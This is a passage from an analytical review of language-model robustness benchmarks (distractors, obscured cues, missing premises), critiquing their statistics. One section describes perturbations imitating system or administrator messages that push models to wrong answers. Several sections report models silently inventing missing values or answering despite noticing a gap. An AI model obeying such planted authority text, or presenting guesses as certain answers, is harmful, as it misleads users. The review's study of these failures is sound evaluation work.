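The rewording could make the garden easier or harder to identify. "Green space" is vaguer than "botanical garden", but "university-affiliated" adds a fact that rules out every garden not affiliated with a university. That fact isn't in the original question, and the model may have taken it from the picture or from the answer it was given.

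The geometry problem is mostly a paraphrase, except that "meets externally" is a weaker way of saying that the two circles are tangent. The proof depends on tangency, because if the circles merely crossed at K, the line in question would not generally bisect the angle. However, "externally" suggests tangency, and the diagram should confirm it.

Only the question about the solid clearly loses information it needs. The left and right views are both at right angles to the front and top views, so "the remaining orthogonal direction" could mean either. For a lopsided object, the left and right outlines are mirror images, and if both appear among the four options, two answers are defensible. Convention might settle which view is meant, but Chinese technical drawings normally add the left view and American ones the right.

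These seven examples show that the set of 476 mixes real blurring with ordinary paraphrase. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how common each kind of change is.

### Accuracy with obscured cues

| Model | Original (%) | Obscured cues (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 51.47 | 37.82 | 13.65 | 27% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 48.32 | 41.60 | 6.72 | 14% |
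| o3 | 46.64 | 40.55 | 6.09 | 13% |
| o4-mini | 46.64 | 39.29 | 7.35 | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.80 | 39.71 | 6.09 | 13% |
| Grok-4 | 42.48 | 37.77 | 4.71 | 11% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 39.71 | 37.61 | 2.10 | 5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 38.24 | 34.24 | 4.00 | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.89 | 22.27 | 3.62 | 14% |

Every model did worse. Gemini-3-Pro fell from first place to fifth, and its drop from 245 correct answers to 180 is well outside the margin of error. o3's net loss of 29 questions is significant in a paired comparison unless more than about 220 of the 476 results changed in either direction, which is unlikely. Gemini-2.5-Pro's net loss of 10 would be significant only if no more than 26 results changed. Its drop in Wang and colleagues' preprint was even smaller, at 0.8 points, so there is little evidence that the rewording affected it.

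Obscured cues did more harm than misleading hints to Gemini-3-Pro, which lost 13.7 points from obscured cues and 6.4 from hints. GPT-5.1 lost 6.1 and 10.7 points, respectively. Wang and colleagues' conclusion in the preprint that obscured cues did less harm therefore no longer holds for every model. The comparison is also uneven, because the scores with hints cover all 1,307 questions, including those without images.

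The judge model's scores for reasoning quality did not follow accuracy. Completeness and coherence both rose for four of the seven models in the main results:

| Model | Completeness, original → obscured | Coherence, original → obscured |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.67 → 84.13 | 86.78 → 88.24 |
| o3 | 78.40 → 79.67 | 80.61 → 81.88 |
| Grok-4 | 76.41 → 78.25 | 78.63 → 80.31 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 67.64 → 65.88 | 73.64 → 72.62 |
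| GPT-5.1 | 66.93 → 68.55 | 74.08 → 74.68 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 66.78 → 58.09 | 70.07 → 61.36 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 66.64 → 64.58 | 71.49 → 69.99 |

Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that writing a well-structured solution and reaching the right answer are partly separate. The judge model can miss an error in reading the picture, just as it can miss a false premise in a hint. However, the increases are under two points and have no margins of error. Both scores also rose by the same amount for each model, 1.27 for o3 and 1.46 for o4-mini, which may mean that the judge model barely distinguishes between the two scores.

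### Does a drop show over-dependence on wording?

Wang and colleagues argue that a model that still answers correctly is robust, and that a fall in accuracy reveals over-dependence on localised cues in the text. But the procedure deliberately targets information the solver needs. Someone who relies on the tangency of the two circles is reasoning properly, and if the rewording hid that fact beyond recovery, an expert geometer would fail too. A fall in accuracy therefore shows over-dependence only if a solver can still recover the information from the picture or the rest of the text.

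*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this condition precisely. For a question q with context c, F(c, q) is the set of answers that the information supports. The question is answerable if F(c, q) has exactly one member, and under-specified otherwise. For the baker who fills six trays, "as many rolls as a spider has legs" keeps the set at {38}. "Several rolls" enlarges it to every non-negative value of 6n − 10, where n is the number of rolls per tray, including 32, 38 and 44.

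A small loss of precision can remove information needed to solve a problem. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this on purpose in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*. Their procedure resembles MorphoBench's. A model draws a graph of how a problem's conditions lead to its answer, picks a condition on the solution path, and removes or blurs it. In one problem, Jayant introduces a man as his wife's father's son, which makes him a brother-in-law. In the altered version, the man is part of the wife's father's extended family, so he could also be a cousin or an uncle. Tong and colleagues count that as a missing premise, but a designer who meant only to obscure a cue could write the same sentence by accident.

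Checking for such accidents isn't trivial. Tong and colleagues had experts label 556 candidate questions, and the results of the automatic filter for unanswerable questions differed from the experts' labels on 7% of them.

If one in eight of MorphoBench's altered questions had become unanswerable, spread evenly over easy and hard questions, each model would lose about an eighth of its correct answers, or 12.5%, however well it reasoned. Seven of the nine models had relative drops of between 10% and 16%, so flawed questions alone could explain most of the drops. This doesn't prove that an eighth of the questions are invalid, because a rewording that made certain questions harder for every model would leave a similar pattern. Flawed questions also can't explain why Gemini-3-Pro lost 27%, unless they happened to be ones that it was especially good at. The main evidence against flawed questions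 as the explanation is that experts approved the altered set.

Two further tests would help explain the drop in accuracy. People who can solve the original questions could try the altered ones, and if they failed, that would indicate that the changes had removed needed information. The models could also answer paraphrases that keep every precise term, which would show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliar wording.

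### Deleting the information: Math-RoB

Yu, Jing and colleagues (2025) introduced the Math-RoB benchmark in *Benchmarking Reasoning Robustness in Large Language Models*. For one part of it, they deleted key data from 40 algebraic problems in MATH-500. One original problem defines f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(x) = x + 1 and asks for g(f(5) − 1), which is 7. The altered version keeps both definitions but asks for the value of "g(_)", with the input left blank.

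Yu and colleagues then measured how often a model filled in the missing data on its first attempt, which they called the memory completion rate.

| Model | Memory completion rate |
|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| Kimi | 18% |

All six rates are consistent with 34 questions, and two of them (56% and 74%) can't come from 40 questions. Yu and colleagues write that the deletions made "some" of the questions unsolvable or incomplete, so perhaps the researchers left out six that could still be answered. With 34 questions, the margin of error on a rate of 50% is about ±17 points. Kimi's rate is clearly lower than the others, but the order of the rest could be due to chance.

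One of their examples asks for the remainder when the sum of the numbers from 1 to 12, which is 78, is divided by a number they deleted. One response used 7 without comment and answered 1. Another noted that the divisor was missing, assumed 10 because it was the most common choice, and answered 8. Yu and colleagues occasionally saw this second pattern in Kimi and DeepSeek, which recognised partway through that information was missing but usually tried to fill it in anyway.

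Yu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on memory, and suggest that the training data included similar examples, or even the same problems. The completion rate can't establish this, because it counts any filled gap, whatever the value. A model that recalled a specific problem would fill in the deleted number, and 7 and 10 can't both be that number. The results are better evidence of guessing, which Yu and colleagues also describe, than of recall. Counting how often the invented values matched the deleted ones would help to distinguish guessing from recall. A model may also treat a blank in a mathematics problem as a printing error and do its best with the damaged question, which isn't necessarily a failure of logic.

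### Do newer models notice?

Studies from 2026 use more fluent questions, with no blank to show that something was deleted. Tong and colleagues' Missing-Premise Benchmark has 274 of them, each checked by people. In one, Olivia attempts all ten problems in a contest and scores 29. The original question gives 5 points for a correct answer and takes away 2 for a wrong one, so she got 7 right. The altered version says only that correct answers add points and wrong ones subtract them, so she could also have got 9 right, if a correct answer earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 7.

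Tong and colleagues grade each response by what the model does about the gap. For the baker with "several rolls" on each of six trays, the grades would work like this:

| Behaviour | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a value silently | 0 | "38 rolls are left." |
| States an assumption | 25 | "Assuming 8 rolls per tray, 38 are left." |
| Declines to answer | 50 | "There isn't enough information." |
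| Answers conditionally | 75 | "6n − 10, where n is the number per tray." |
| Asks for the missing fact | 100 | "How many rolls are on each tray?" |

GPT-5 scored highest in the comparison, averaging 20.07, and the other models scored between about 4 and 12. Declining, answering conditionally or asking a question each earns at least 50, so GPT-5 did one of these in at most about 40% of cases. The order of the scale is partly a matter of taste, since a formula may be more useful than a question to someone who can't reply, and an openly stated assumption is often good help. But for nearly all of these models, most responses must have been at the bottom of the scale, which would be poor under any reasonable order.

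Gu and colleagues found a similar weakness with a simpler measure. The models they tested had high accuracy on solvable questions but declined to answer only 18.6% to 41.4% of under-specified ones. Newer models may do better.

A model may also notice that information is missing and answer anyway. Gu and colleagues used a judge model, which they validated against human annotations, to look for signs in a model's reasoning that it had recognised the gap. After they trained a version of Qwen3 on questions with missing information, it recognised the gap in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%, so in at least 14% of cases it recognised the gap and still answered. Scoring only the final answers would not distinguish these cases from those where the model missed the gap.

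In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and warned them in the prompt that information might be missing. When the models identified a gap, they did so within about the first quarter of their reasoning. Yet they tended to write more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, and they were less reliable at declining to answer than versions of the same models without the extra training in reasoning.

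People did better than the models. The 83 participants in the analysis recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though less accurately than answerable ones, and spent about as long on both. The comparison somewhat favours the participants, because they saw examples of both kinds beforehand and chose between two buttons, "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to point out in their own words that a question was unanswerable.

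Training may explain part of the difference. Tong and colleagues first gave Qwen3-8B some practice with missing premises, then trained it to give correct final answers to complete problems, with no reward for spotting incomplete ones. This second step raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 83.7% to 93.9% but lowered its score on the Missing-Premise Benchmark from 22.81 to 8.66. Llama-3.1-8B, which had no practice with missing premises, improved slightly on the benchmark after the same kind of answer training, from 3.28 to 6.18. Training on answers alone may mostly erase a recently learned habit of spotting missing premises, and it certainly doesn't teach that habit well.

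Whether a model objects can also depend on what fills the gap. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a question about the total price of 14 items whose price was never given. When the question included the irrelevant fact that the seller, Jones, was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total. When the question included an invented price of $3, it answered $42 without comment. The model could evidently tell when a number was missing, but it didn't check where a number had come from. (A reader could fairly take "given that Jones sells each of them for $3" as permission to use the price.)

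### What counts as a correct answer

Once a question has no single answer, the original answer key is wrong. Under that key, a model that had memorised the baker problem and ignored the change would get a point for answering 38, while one that replied "6n − 10" would get nothing. The right response is to point out the missing information, because the question doesn't support a definite answer. Accuracy then measures whether the model recognises and reports what is missing. The accuracy drop no longer applies, because it compares two versions with the same correct answer.

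*Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) removes essential premises from 865 GSM8K problems and 1,130 problems from another mathematics set, and accepts only "insufficient information" as correct. Its prompt tells the model that this answer is available. This makes grading easy, but it also warns the model that information may be missing, which real users rarely do.

*RealFin* (2026) takes multiple-choice financial questions, removes a necessary premise and replaces the original correct option with "None of the above". Models often chose a specific option anyway. But a model could also choose "None of the above" because it assumed the usual value for the missing premise, worked out the original answer and didn't find it in the list. The model would score full marks without detecting that anything was missing. Keeping the original answer and adding an option such as "Cannot be determined" would be a better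 test.

A set that contains only unanswerable questions has the opposite weakness, because a model that always declines would score 100%. The questions therefore need to be mixed with complete ones, and the two types scored separately. For example, when Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, it scored 48.72 on the Missing-Premise Benchmark, but its GSM8K accuracy was 88.0%, almost six points lower than after training on answers alone. When they also rewarded it for asking for clarification or answering conditionally, it scored 51.73 on the Missing-Premise Benchmark and 91.5% on GSM8K.

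MorphoBench keeps the original answer key when it obscures a question's cues. A model that replied that "the remaining orthogonal direction" could be left or right would therefore be marked wrong, just like one that misread the drawing. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the lost points came from replies like this.

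## Accuracy curves as distractors or severity increase

To plot an accuracy curve with more than two points, a benchmark designer needs a quantity to increase in steps, such as the number of distractors, the amount of changed text or the size of the problem.

### Adding distractors one at a time: GSM-DC

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a benchmark, GSM-DC, in which the researchers set the number of distractors. GSM-DC generates the whole problem, instead of adding one irrelevant sentence to an existing problem as GSM-IC does, and can include many distractors without affecting the answer.

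A program first builds a dependency graph, in which each node is a quantity and each arrow points from one quantity to another that depends on it. This resembles MorphoBench's proof graph, except that the program draws the graph first and writes the question from it. The graph has no cycles, so no quantity depends on itself. The program then fixes the solution path, which lists the quantities needed for the answer, ordered so that a solver can work out each one from those before it. A longer path requires more reasoning steps.

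Next, the program attaches m distractor nodes. A distractor can be a plain number or can depend on other quantities, including those on the solution path. But nothing on the solution path depends on a distractor, so adding distractors can't change the answer. Finally, the program uses templates to turn the graph into sentences and shuffles the relevant and irrelevant ones together.

Yang and colleagues' example, in slightly more natural English, has five statements:

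| Statement | Role |
|---|---|
| Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. | Needed |
| Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets. | Distractor (plain number) |
| Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. | Needed |
| The number of Seafood Supermarkets on Arts Campus is the sum of Science Park's Zion Markets and Arts Campus's T&T Supermarkets and Meat Markets. | Distractor (depends on the solution path) |
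| Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. | Needed |

The question is how many Meat Markets Arts Campus has. Science Park has 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets, so in ordinary arithmetic the answer would be 4 × 4 = 16. GSM-DC uses arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so the correct answer is 1. The numbers therefore stay small however long the problem is.

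The method avoids the dispute over GSM-NoOp's clauses, because the graph guarantees that the distractors are irrelevant. The prompt also includes the rule that anything the problem doesn't mention doesn't exist, which rules out doubts like whether the baker already had other rolls in the shop. But the problems don't read like anything a person would write. One of the hardest two-step examples has 16 statements about supermarkets, only two of which matter.

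### Three scores

Yang and colleagues give each solution three all-or-nothing scores. Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities the model has already defined. Path accuracy requires the right quantities and dependencies but ignores arithmetic mistakes. Answer accuracy requires only the right final answer.

In one example, GPT-4o-mini chose all the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0, when the answer modulo 5 is 4. The solution passed on path accuracy but failed on the other two scores. The mistake had nothing to do with distractors, so low step accuracy can partly reflect trouble with unfamiliar arithmetic.

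A model can also reach the right answer through a wrong step. One solution in the appendix subtracts the wrong quantity, but the final answer is still correct because that quantity and the right one both happen to equal 2. With only five possible answers, guessing would be right 20% of the time. Answer accuracy therefore gives credit to some flawed solutions, while step accuracy penalises any slip. The automatic checker is imperfect too. In the same solution, it marks the work as wrong starting two calculations before the real mistake, at a step that is both correct and necessary.

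### From 1 to 15 distractors

The team tested six models on problems with 1 to 15 distractors and two to five reasoning steps, using 100 problems for each combination. Every prompt included five worked examples and a description of how the quantities were related. Accuracy fell for all six models as distractors increased. These are the step accuracies for two of them on five-step problems:

| Model | 1 distractor | 15 distractors | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
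|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-Beta | 43% | 19% | 24 | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 2% | 24 | 92% |

Yang and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's decline as steeper, which is true only of the relative drop. Both drops are well outside the margin of error, which is about ±12 points for Grok-3-Beta and ±9 for GPT-4.1 if each end of the curve used different problems. Answer accuracy stayed relatively high, which they attribute to the worked examples, which taught the models the required format. The one-in-five chance of guessing correctly must also help.

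These curves start at one distractor, so they have no distractor-free baseline. Grok-3-Beta's 43% may already include much of the harm from distractors, or it may mostly reflect the difficulty of five steps of arithmetic modulo 5.

The slope of such a curve is a simple summary of it. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) fits straight lines to accuracy as problems gain digits or operations, and leaves out the hardest problems, where several curves flatten near zero. A straight line between the ends of each GSM-DC curve gives a loss of 1.7 points per extra distractor for both models. But GPT-4.1's accuracy is almost zero at 15 distractors, so its curve would have to flatten beyond that point.

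### Does the error follow a power law?

Yang and colleagues summarise their curves with a power law instead. If E(m) is the error rate with m distractors, they find that roughly

E(m) ∝ m^δ,

where a larger exponent δ means that errors grow faster. For Grok-3-Beta, they report that δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to about 0.49 on five-step problems, and they conclude that distractors do more harm when the reasoning is longer.

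The second exponent doesn't fit the step accuracies. Grok-3-Beta's error rate on five-step problems went from 57% with one distractor to 81% with 15. A power law through those two points has an exponent of

δ = ln(81/57) / ln(15) = 0.351 / 2.708 ≈ 0.13.

An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 15^0.49, or about 3.8, raising it from 57% to an impossible 215%. The predicted rate would already exceed 100% at four distractors.

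Yang and colleagues don't explain how they fitted the exponents, but they could have obtained 0.49 in several ways. They may have used path or answer accuracy, although this would require an error rate of at most about 27% with one distractor. They may have added a constant to the formula, which would let the exponent take almost any value. Or they may have fitted the odds of an error, which have no upper limit. Grok-3-Beta's odds rose from 57:43 to 81:19, which gives an exponent of 0.43.

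Even a correct exponent would be hard to interpret, because it depends on how much the error rate can rise. GPT-4.1 started with an error rate of 74%, so its exponent over this range could not exceed 0.11. Its exponent is 0.10, lower than Grok-3-Beta's, even though GPT-4.1 lost nearly all its accuracy.

The claim about longer reasoning also needs care because distractors can lower accuracy by more points on long problems even if they do the same harm at every step. Suppose each step succeeds independently with the same probability. To match Grok-3-Beta's results on five-step problems, that probability would have to fall from 84.5% with one distractor to 71.7% with 15. The same change would lower accuracy on two-step problems from 71% to 51%, a drop of 20 points, compared with 24 on five-step problems.

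### Training with distractors

Yang and colleagues tested whether models can learn to ignore distractors by training Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps. They varied the number of distractors in the training problems and measured step accuracy on new problems of similar length.

| Distractors in training | Tested without distractors | Tested with distractors | Gap (points) |
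|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.95% | 35.91% | 46.0 |
| Light | 67.33% | 64.79% | 2.5 |
| Medium | 69.39% | 65.79% | 3.6 |
| Hard | 82.30% | 77.95% | 4.4 |
| Mixed | 78.09% | 73.23% | 4.9 |

Training on the hardest distractors cut the gap from 46 points to about four without lowering accuracy on clean problems. Susceptibility to these distractors is therefore not a fixed limit, even for a very small model. (The light and medium versions also closed the gap, but partly because they did much worse on clean problems.)

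The improvement didn't carry over to much longer reasoning. On problems with 16 to 22 steps, the model trained on hard distractors scored 19.9% without distractors and 18.6% with them. A search method that tried several next steps and kept the most promising ones raised the score with distractors to 24.2%. The training and test problems also came from the same generator, so a model could have learned to start from the final question and trace back only what it needs. That method is sound for GSM-DC but harder to apply to ordinary prose, where the dependencies are less explicit.

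### Distractors in Bengali problems

None of the six models in the GSM-DC curves was a reasoning model, trained to write out long reasoning before answering. Two studies in Bengali (Bangla) extend the evidence, but neither tests the most advanced models of 2026.

In *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) added one to four distractors to 60 school problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 both lost about 20% of their accuracy with two distractors, and DeepSeek V3 did worse than Gemini with three or four.

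In the printed example, Mintu and Sentu have toy cars. If Sentu gave Mintu two cars, they would have the same number, but he takes two from Mintu instead and now has twice as many as Mintu. The correct answer is that Mintu started with 10 and Sentu with 14. The first distractor is that they had fewer than 25 cars in total, which is true of the correct answer and so shouldn't change it. But Gemini changed its answer to 6 and 10, which would leave Sentu with three times as many cars as Mintu instead of twice as many.

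When a second distractor gave the price of the cars, DeepSeek replied that its previous answer was still valid. This suggests that the researchers entered successive versions in the same chat. If so, a mistake with one distractor could carry over to later versions, and the points on the curve would not be independent.

The other study, by Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *†DAGGER*, is much larger but has only two points per model, with and without distractors. They altered Bengali versions of two sets of school problems, MGSM and MSVAMP, to produce 3,685 questions with an average of 2.7 distractors each. They used three types of distractor, which for the baker problem might look like this:

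| Type | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related entity | The same kind of quantity, but for someone or something else | The baker across the road fills 9 trays with rolls. |
| Orthogonal attribute | A different property of the same objects | Each tray weighs 2 kilograms. |
| Null-effect event | Something that didn't happen or was reversed | The baker planned to make 20 more rolls but ran out of flour. |

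Related entities caused the most errors, with error rates between 46% and 94% depending on the kind of model. This fits GSM-IC's earlier result that a distractor on the problem's topic causes more errors than an off-topic one.

Al Nazi and colleagues tested two reasoning models, both from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, and five standard models. The table also gives the average response length in tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write).

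| Model | Problem set | Original | With distractors | Drop (points) | Tokens, original → with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning) | MGSM | 88.0% | 70.5% | 17.5 | 2,074 → 3,662 |
| Qwen 3 8B (reasoning) | MSVAMP | 81.1% | 66.9% | 14.2 | 1,802 → 3,534 |
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning) | MGSM | 82.8% | 62.9% | 19.9 | 2,068 → 3,842 |
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning) | MSVAMP | 78.2% | 63.1% | 15.1 | 1,767 → 3,522 |
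| Gemma 3 12B | MGSM | 76.8% | 54.3% | 22.5 | 582 → 659 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MSVAMP | 72.3% | 48.7% | 23.6 | 518 → 612 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | MSVAMP | 53.7% | 13.0% | 40.7 | 336 → 710 |

The reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, less than most of the standard models did. But they used about five times as many tokens overall, and distractors nearly doubled the length of their responses. Some of their lost accuracy may be due to the token limit. Al Nazi and colleagues limited responses to 7,168 tokens, and the reasoning models' responses averaged more than 3,500, so some probably reached the limit before giving an answer. Counting those separately would show how many errors came from the distractors themselves.

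It is also unclear whether all the distractors were irrelevant. GPT-4.1 checked that each one preserved the answer, and a native speaker with mathematical training then reviewed them. Three versions of each of the 1,250 original problems would give at most 3,750 altered questions, so about 98% passed. By contrast, both auditing models in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* rejected most of the distractors they checked. The Bengali distractors may be better because their types are quite narrowly defined, but the checks may also have been more lenient.

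DAGGER is a method for reducing the drop. The model writes the problem as a dependency graph and labels each quantity as relevant or not, and a program then calculates the answer from the relevant part. After Gemma 3 12B was trained on this format, using problems with no added distractors, distractors lowered its accuracy by 12.0 points on MSVAMP and 14.4 on MGSM. It used an average of only 359 tokens. In an earlier stage of training, leaving out the relevance labels lowered accuracy by 5.0 points on altered MSVAMP problems but only 0.6 on the originals. Making the model label which quantities are relevant seems to help, but most of the drop from distractors remains.

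### A ladder of severity

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, compares seven kinds of alteration, called families, on one five-level scale. A language model applied them to the 100 GSM8K problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. Six families are meant to preserve the answer, and the seventh makes the question unanswerable.

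The table shows each model's collapse point, the first level at which its accuracy fell below 80% of its baseline. A dash means its accuracy never fell that far.

| Family | What changes | o4-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic variation | Wording | – | – | – | – |
| Input quality | Spelling mistakes and corrupted words | – | – | – | Level 2 |
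| Format | Layout and punctuation | – | – | – | – |
| Context interference | Distractors | – | – | Level 1 | – |
| Context load | On-topic padding | – | – | Level 3 | – |
| Conflicting instructions | Advice or orders to do something else | Level 5 | Level 5 | Level 2 | Level 4 |
| Knowledge boundary | The question has no answer | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 5 |

Automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the 5,673 candidate questions, leaving 4,473. One check looked for the original numbers. For most families, a language model also checked that the altered text still implied the original, or that the added material was irrelevant. For the knowledge-boundary family, a judge model had to confirm that the question was unanswerable. Golsefid didn't compare these judgements with human ones.

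For five families, the level depends on how much of the text actually changed, whatever level the generator was asked to produce. If M is the number of matching characters in the original and altered versions and T is their combined length, the score is

1 − 2M/T.

The original baker problem has 84 characters. Adding "The café next door sells 12 muffins" brings it to 121, and all 84 original characters still match, so the score is 1 − 168/205, or 0.18. If the café sold rolls instead, the distractor would be more confusing but the score would drop to 0.17, because the score measures how much the text changes, not how misleading the change is.

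The score also depends on the length of the original problem. The muffin sentence would score only 0.07 in a problem three times as long. Short problems can therefore reach the higher levels more easily, and they may also be easier to solve. This could hide some of the harm done by longer additions. It could even explain why Phi-4-mini's context load score, which gives more weight to larger changes, was 0.776 when its baseline accuracy was 0.723. Using the same original problems at every level would avoid this bias.

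Conflicting instructions have their own scale and are closer to misleading hints. Level 1 is a mild suggestion, level 2 is a hint to use the wrong operation, and level 3 is an explicit order to ignore something. At levels 4 and 5, the text imitates messages from a system or an administrator. GPT-4o-mini reached its collapse point at level 2, but o4-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash did not reach theirs until level 5. At the higher levels, a model may answer wrongly more because it is following an apparent authority than because its arithmetic is poor.

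#### Why accuracy falls sharply at level 5

With all the families combined, accuracy fell gently up to level 4 and then sharply. Between baseline and level 5, it fell from 98% to 65% for o4-mini, 94% to 46% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, 89% to 41% for GPT-4o-mini and 72% to 41% for Phi-4-mini.

Golsefid attributes the sudden drop to the knowledge-boundary questions, whose five levels are really five different kinds of question. A judge model gives full marks for rejecting or flagging the problem and none for a confident answer.

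| Level | Why the question has no answer | Scores across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential information is missing | 0.92–0.95 |
| 2 | It relies on fabricated evidence | 0.78–0.90 |
| 3 | Nobody can know the value yet | 0.36–0.74 |
| 4 | It refers to something made up | 0.33–0.67 |
| 5 | Its premise is impossible | 0.07–0.08, except Phi-4-mini at 0.47 |

The models usually pointed out missing information but calculated an answer when the premise was impossible. The instruction to give a final numerical answer in a machine-readable format may have made objections less likely, although it didn't prevent them when information was missing.

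Impossible premises can't explain the whole drop at level 5. Every model answered the same questions, and o4-mini scored 65% at this level despite scoring almost nothing on questions with impossible premises. Those questions could therefore make up at most about 38% of the level, even if o4-mini got everything else right. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 46%, so it got at least 30% of the other level-5 questions wrong, compared with 6% at baseline. Its sharp drop in accuracy under conflicting instructions probably accounts for much of that.

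The combined curve therefore mixes wrong answers to answerable questions with failures to object to unanswerable ones.

The collapse point is also a poor measure for unanswerable questions, because it depends on how good the model is at arithmetic. Collapse means scoring below 0.78 for o4-mini but below 0.58 for Phi-4-mini, so if both recognised 70% of unanswerable questions, only o4-mini would count as having collapsed. The small samples also add some uncertainty, since the 389 knowledge-boundary questions average fewer than 80 per level.

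### Graded behaviour in medical interviews

Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *MedDialBench*, apply a similar idea to medical diagnosis. A language model plays the doctor and interviews a patient, played by Claude Opus 4.5, who can be difficult in five ways and at two levels of severity. Each of the five doctor models saw the same 85 cases. Their average accuracy with a cooperative patient was 78.8%, and it changed as follows:

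| Aspect of behaviour | Moderate level | Change (points) | Extreme level | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | Vague | +0.7 | Incoherent | +2.4 |
| Understanding | Partly mistaken | −5.9 | In complete denial | −10.3 |
| Consistency | Occasional contradictions | −3.1 | Invents symptoms | −22.4 |
| Disclosure | Reluctant | −2.8 | Withholds information | −9.9 |
| Attitude | Impatient | −6.6 | Dominant | −8.2 |

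Vague answers did not measurably reduce accuracy, perhaps because a doctor can ask again. Models can't ask about the obscured cues in MorphoBench. Inventing symptoms reduced accuracy the most and was the only behaviour with a significant effect on all five models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model with cooperative patients at 90.6%, fell to 60.0% and lost its lead to GPT-5.4.

Luo and colleagues describe a gradual decline as the patient's understanding gets worse and a threshold effect for consistency. But contradicting oneself and inventing symptoms are different behaviours, so the threshold effect may come from the change in behaviour rather than from a threshold in severity. Two levels and a baseline are too few to tell which. A better test would vary the number of invented symptoms.

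They also tested pairs of behaviours. Average accuracy fell from a baseline of 78.8% to 56.5% when patients only invented symptoms, and to 68.9% when they only withheld information. If each behaviour independently reduced accuracy by a fixed fraction, the expected accuracy with both would be 0.565 × 0.689 / 0.788, or 49.4%. The actual figure was 40.2%. In one case, a patient with a harmless form of vertigo exaggerated how long an episode had lasted and hid that turning over in bed had triggered it. All five models made the right diagnosis when the patient did only one of these things, but four diagnosed a temporary blockage of blood to the brain when the patient did both.

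No human doctors took the same test, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from a weakness in the models. Invented symptoms are evidence for a different illness, and a doctor who can't examine the patient or order tests may reasonably be misled by them.

### Harder circuits without misleading text

MorphoBench also contains questions that become harder without any hints, distractors or obscured cues. Each describes a sealed electronic circuit, gives its input signals and shows its output as a waveform. The model must choose the list of components and connections that would produce that output. Wang and colleagues define ten difficulty levels by the number of input terminals, each of which receives its own alternating voltage.

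A level-10 question has a different circuit and answer from a level-1 question, so it isn't an altered version of the same question. This means the results aren't accuracy drops in the sense used for distractors and hints, but they show what an accuracy curve can look like when only the problem's structure changes.

| Level | o3 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Likely number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.3% | 75.9% | 29 |
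| 2 | 30.0% | 36.7% | 30 |
| 3 | 48.0% | 16.0% | 25 |
| 4 | 23.1% | 7.7% | 26 |
| 5 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 27 |
| 6 | 39.3% | 7.1% | 28 |
| 7 | 54.2% | 12.5% | 24 |
| 8 | 57.7% | 7.7% | 26 |
| 9 | 44.0% | 0.0% | 25 |
| 10 | 34.8% | 13.0% | 23 |

Wang and colleagues don't give the number of questions at each level, but the percentages are consistent with 23 to 30 questions per level. At level 1, for example, 48.3% and 75.9% are 14 and 22 out of 29. Each percentage therefore has a standard error of up to about 10 points and a 95% margin of error of up to about ±20 points.

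o3's scores go up and down without a trend. Its overall accuracy is about 42%, and the variation between levels is no more than one would expect by chance if its true accuracy were the same throughout. Gemini-2.5-Pro's decline is far too large to be chance, but almost all of it happens by level 3. After that, more terminals make no clear difference.

Each question has six options, so guessing would get about 17% right, or about 34 of the 204 questions. From level 3 onwards, Gemini-2.5-Pro got only about 16 right, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model may have consistently favoured a tempting wrong option, or it may often have failed to give a valid answer, for example by running out of space or choosing two options. Qwen3-VL-32B chose two in one of Wang and colleagues' case studies. The published scores don't separate invalid answers from wrong ones, so part of this steep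 curve could be due to the answer format.

Wang and colleagues suggest that o3 was less sensitive to the number of terminals because it can use external tools. This is plausible, since a program that simulates circuits could test all six options and would hardly be affected by a few more terminals. But a model that used such a program well should have got far more than 42% right. They don't report o3's accuracy without tools, which would be the obvious way to test their explanation. The number of terminals doesn't seem to measure difficulty, at least for o3.

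## One irrelevant passage in graduate economics problems

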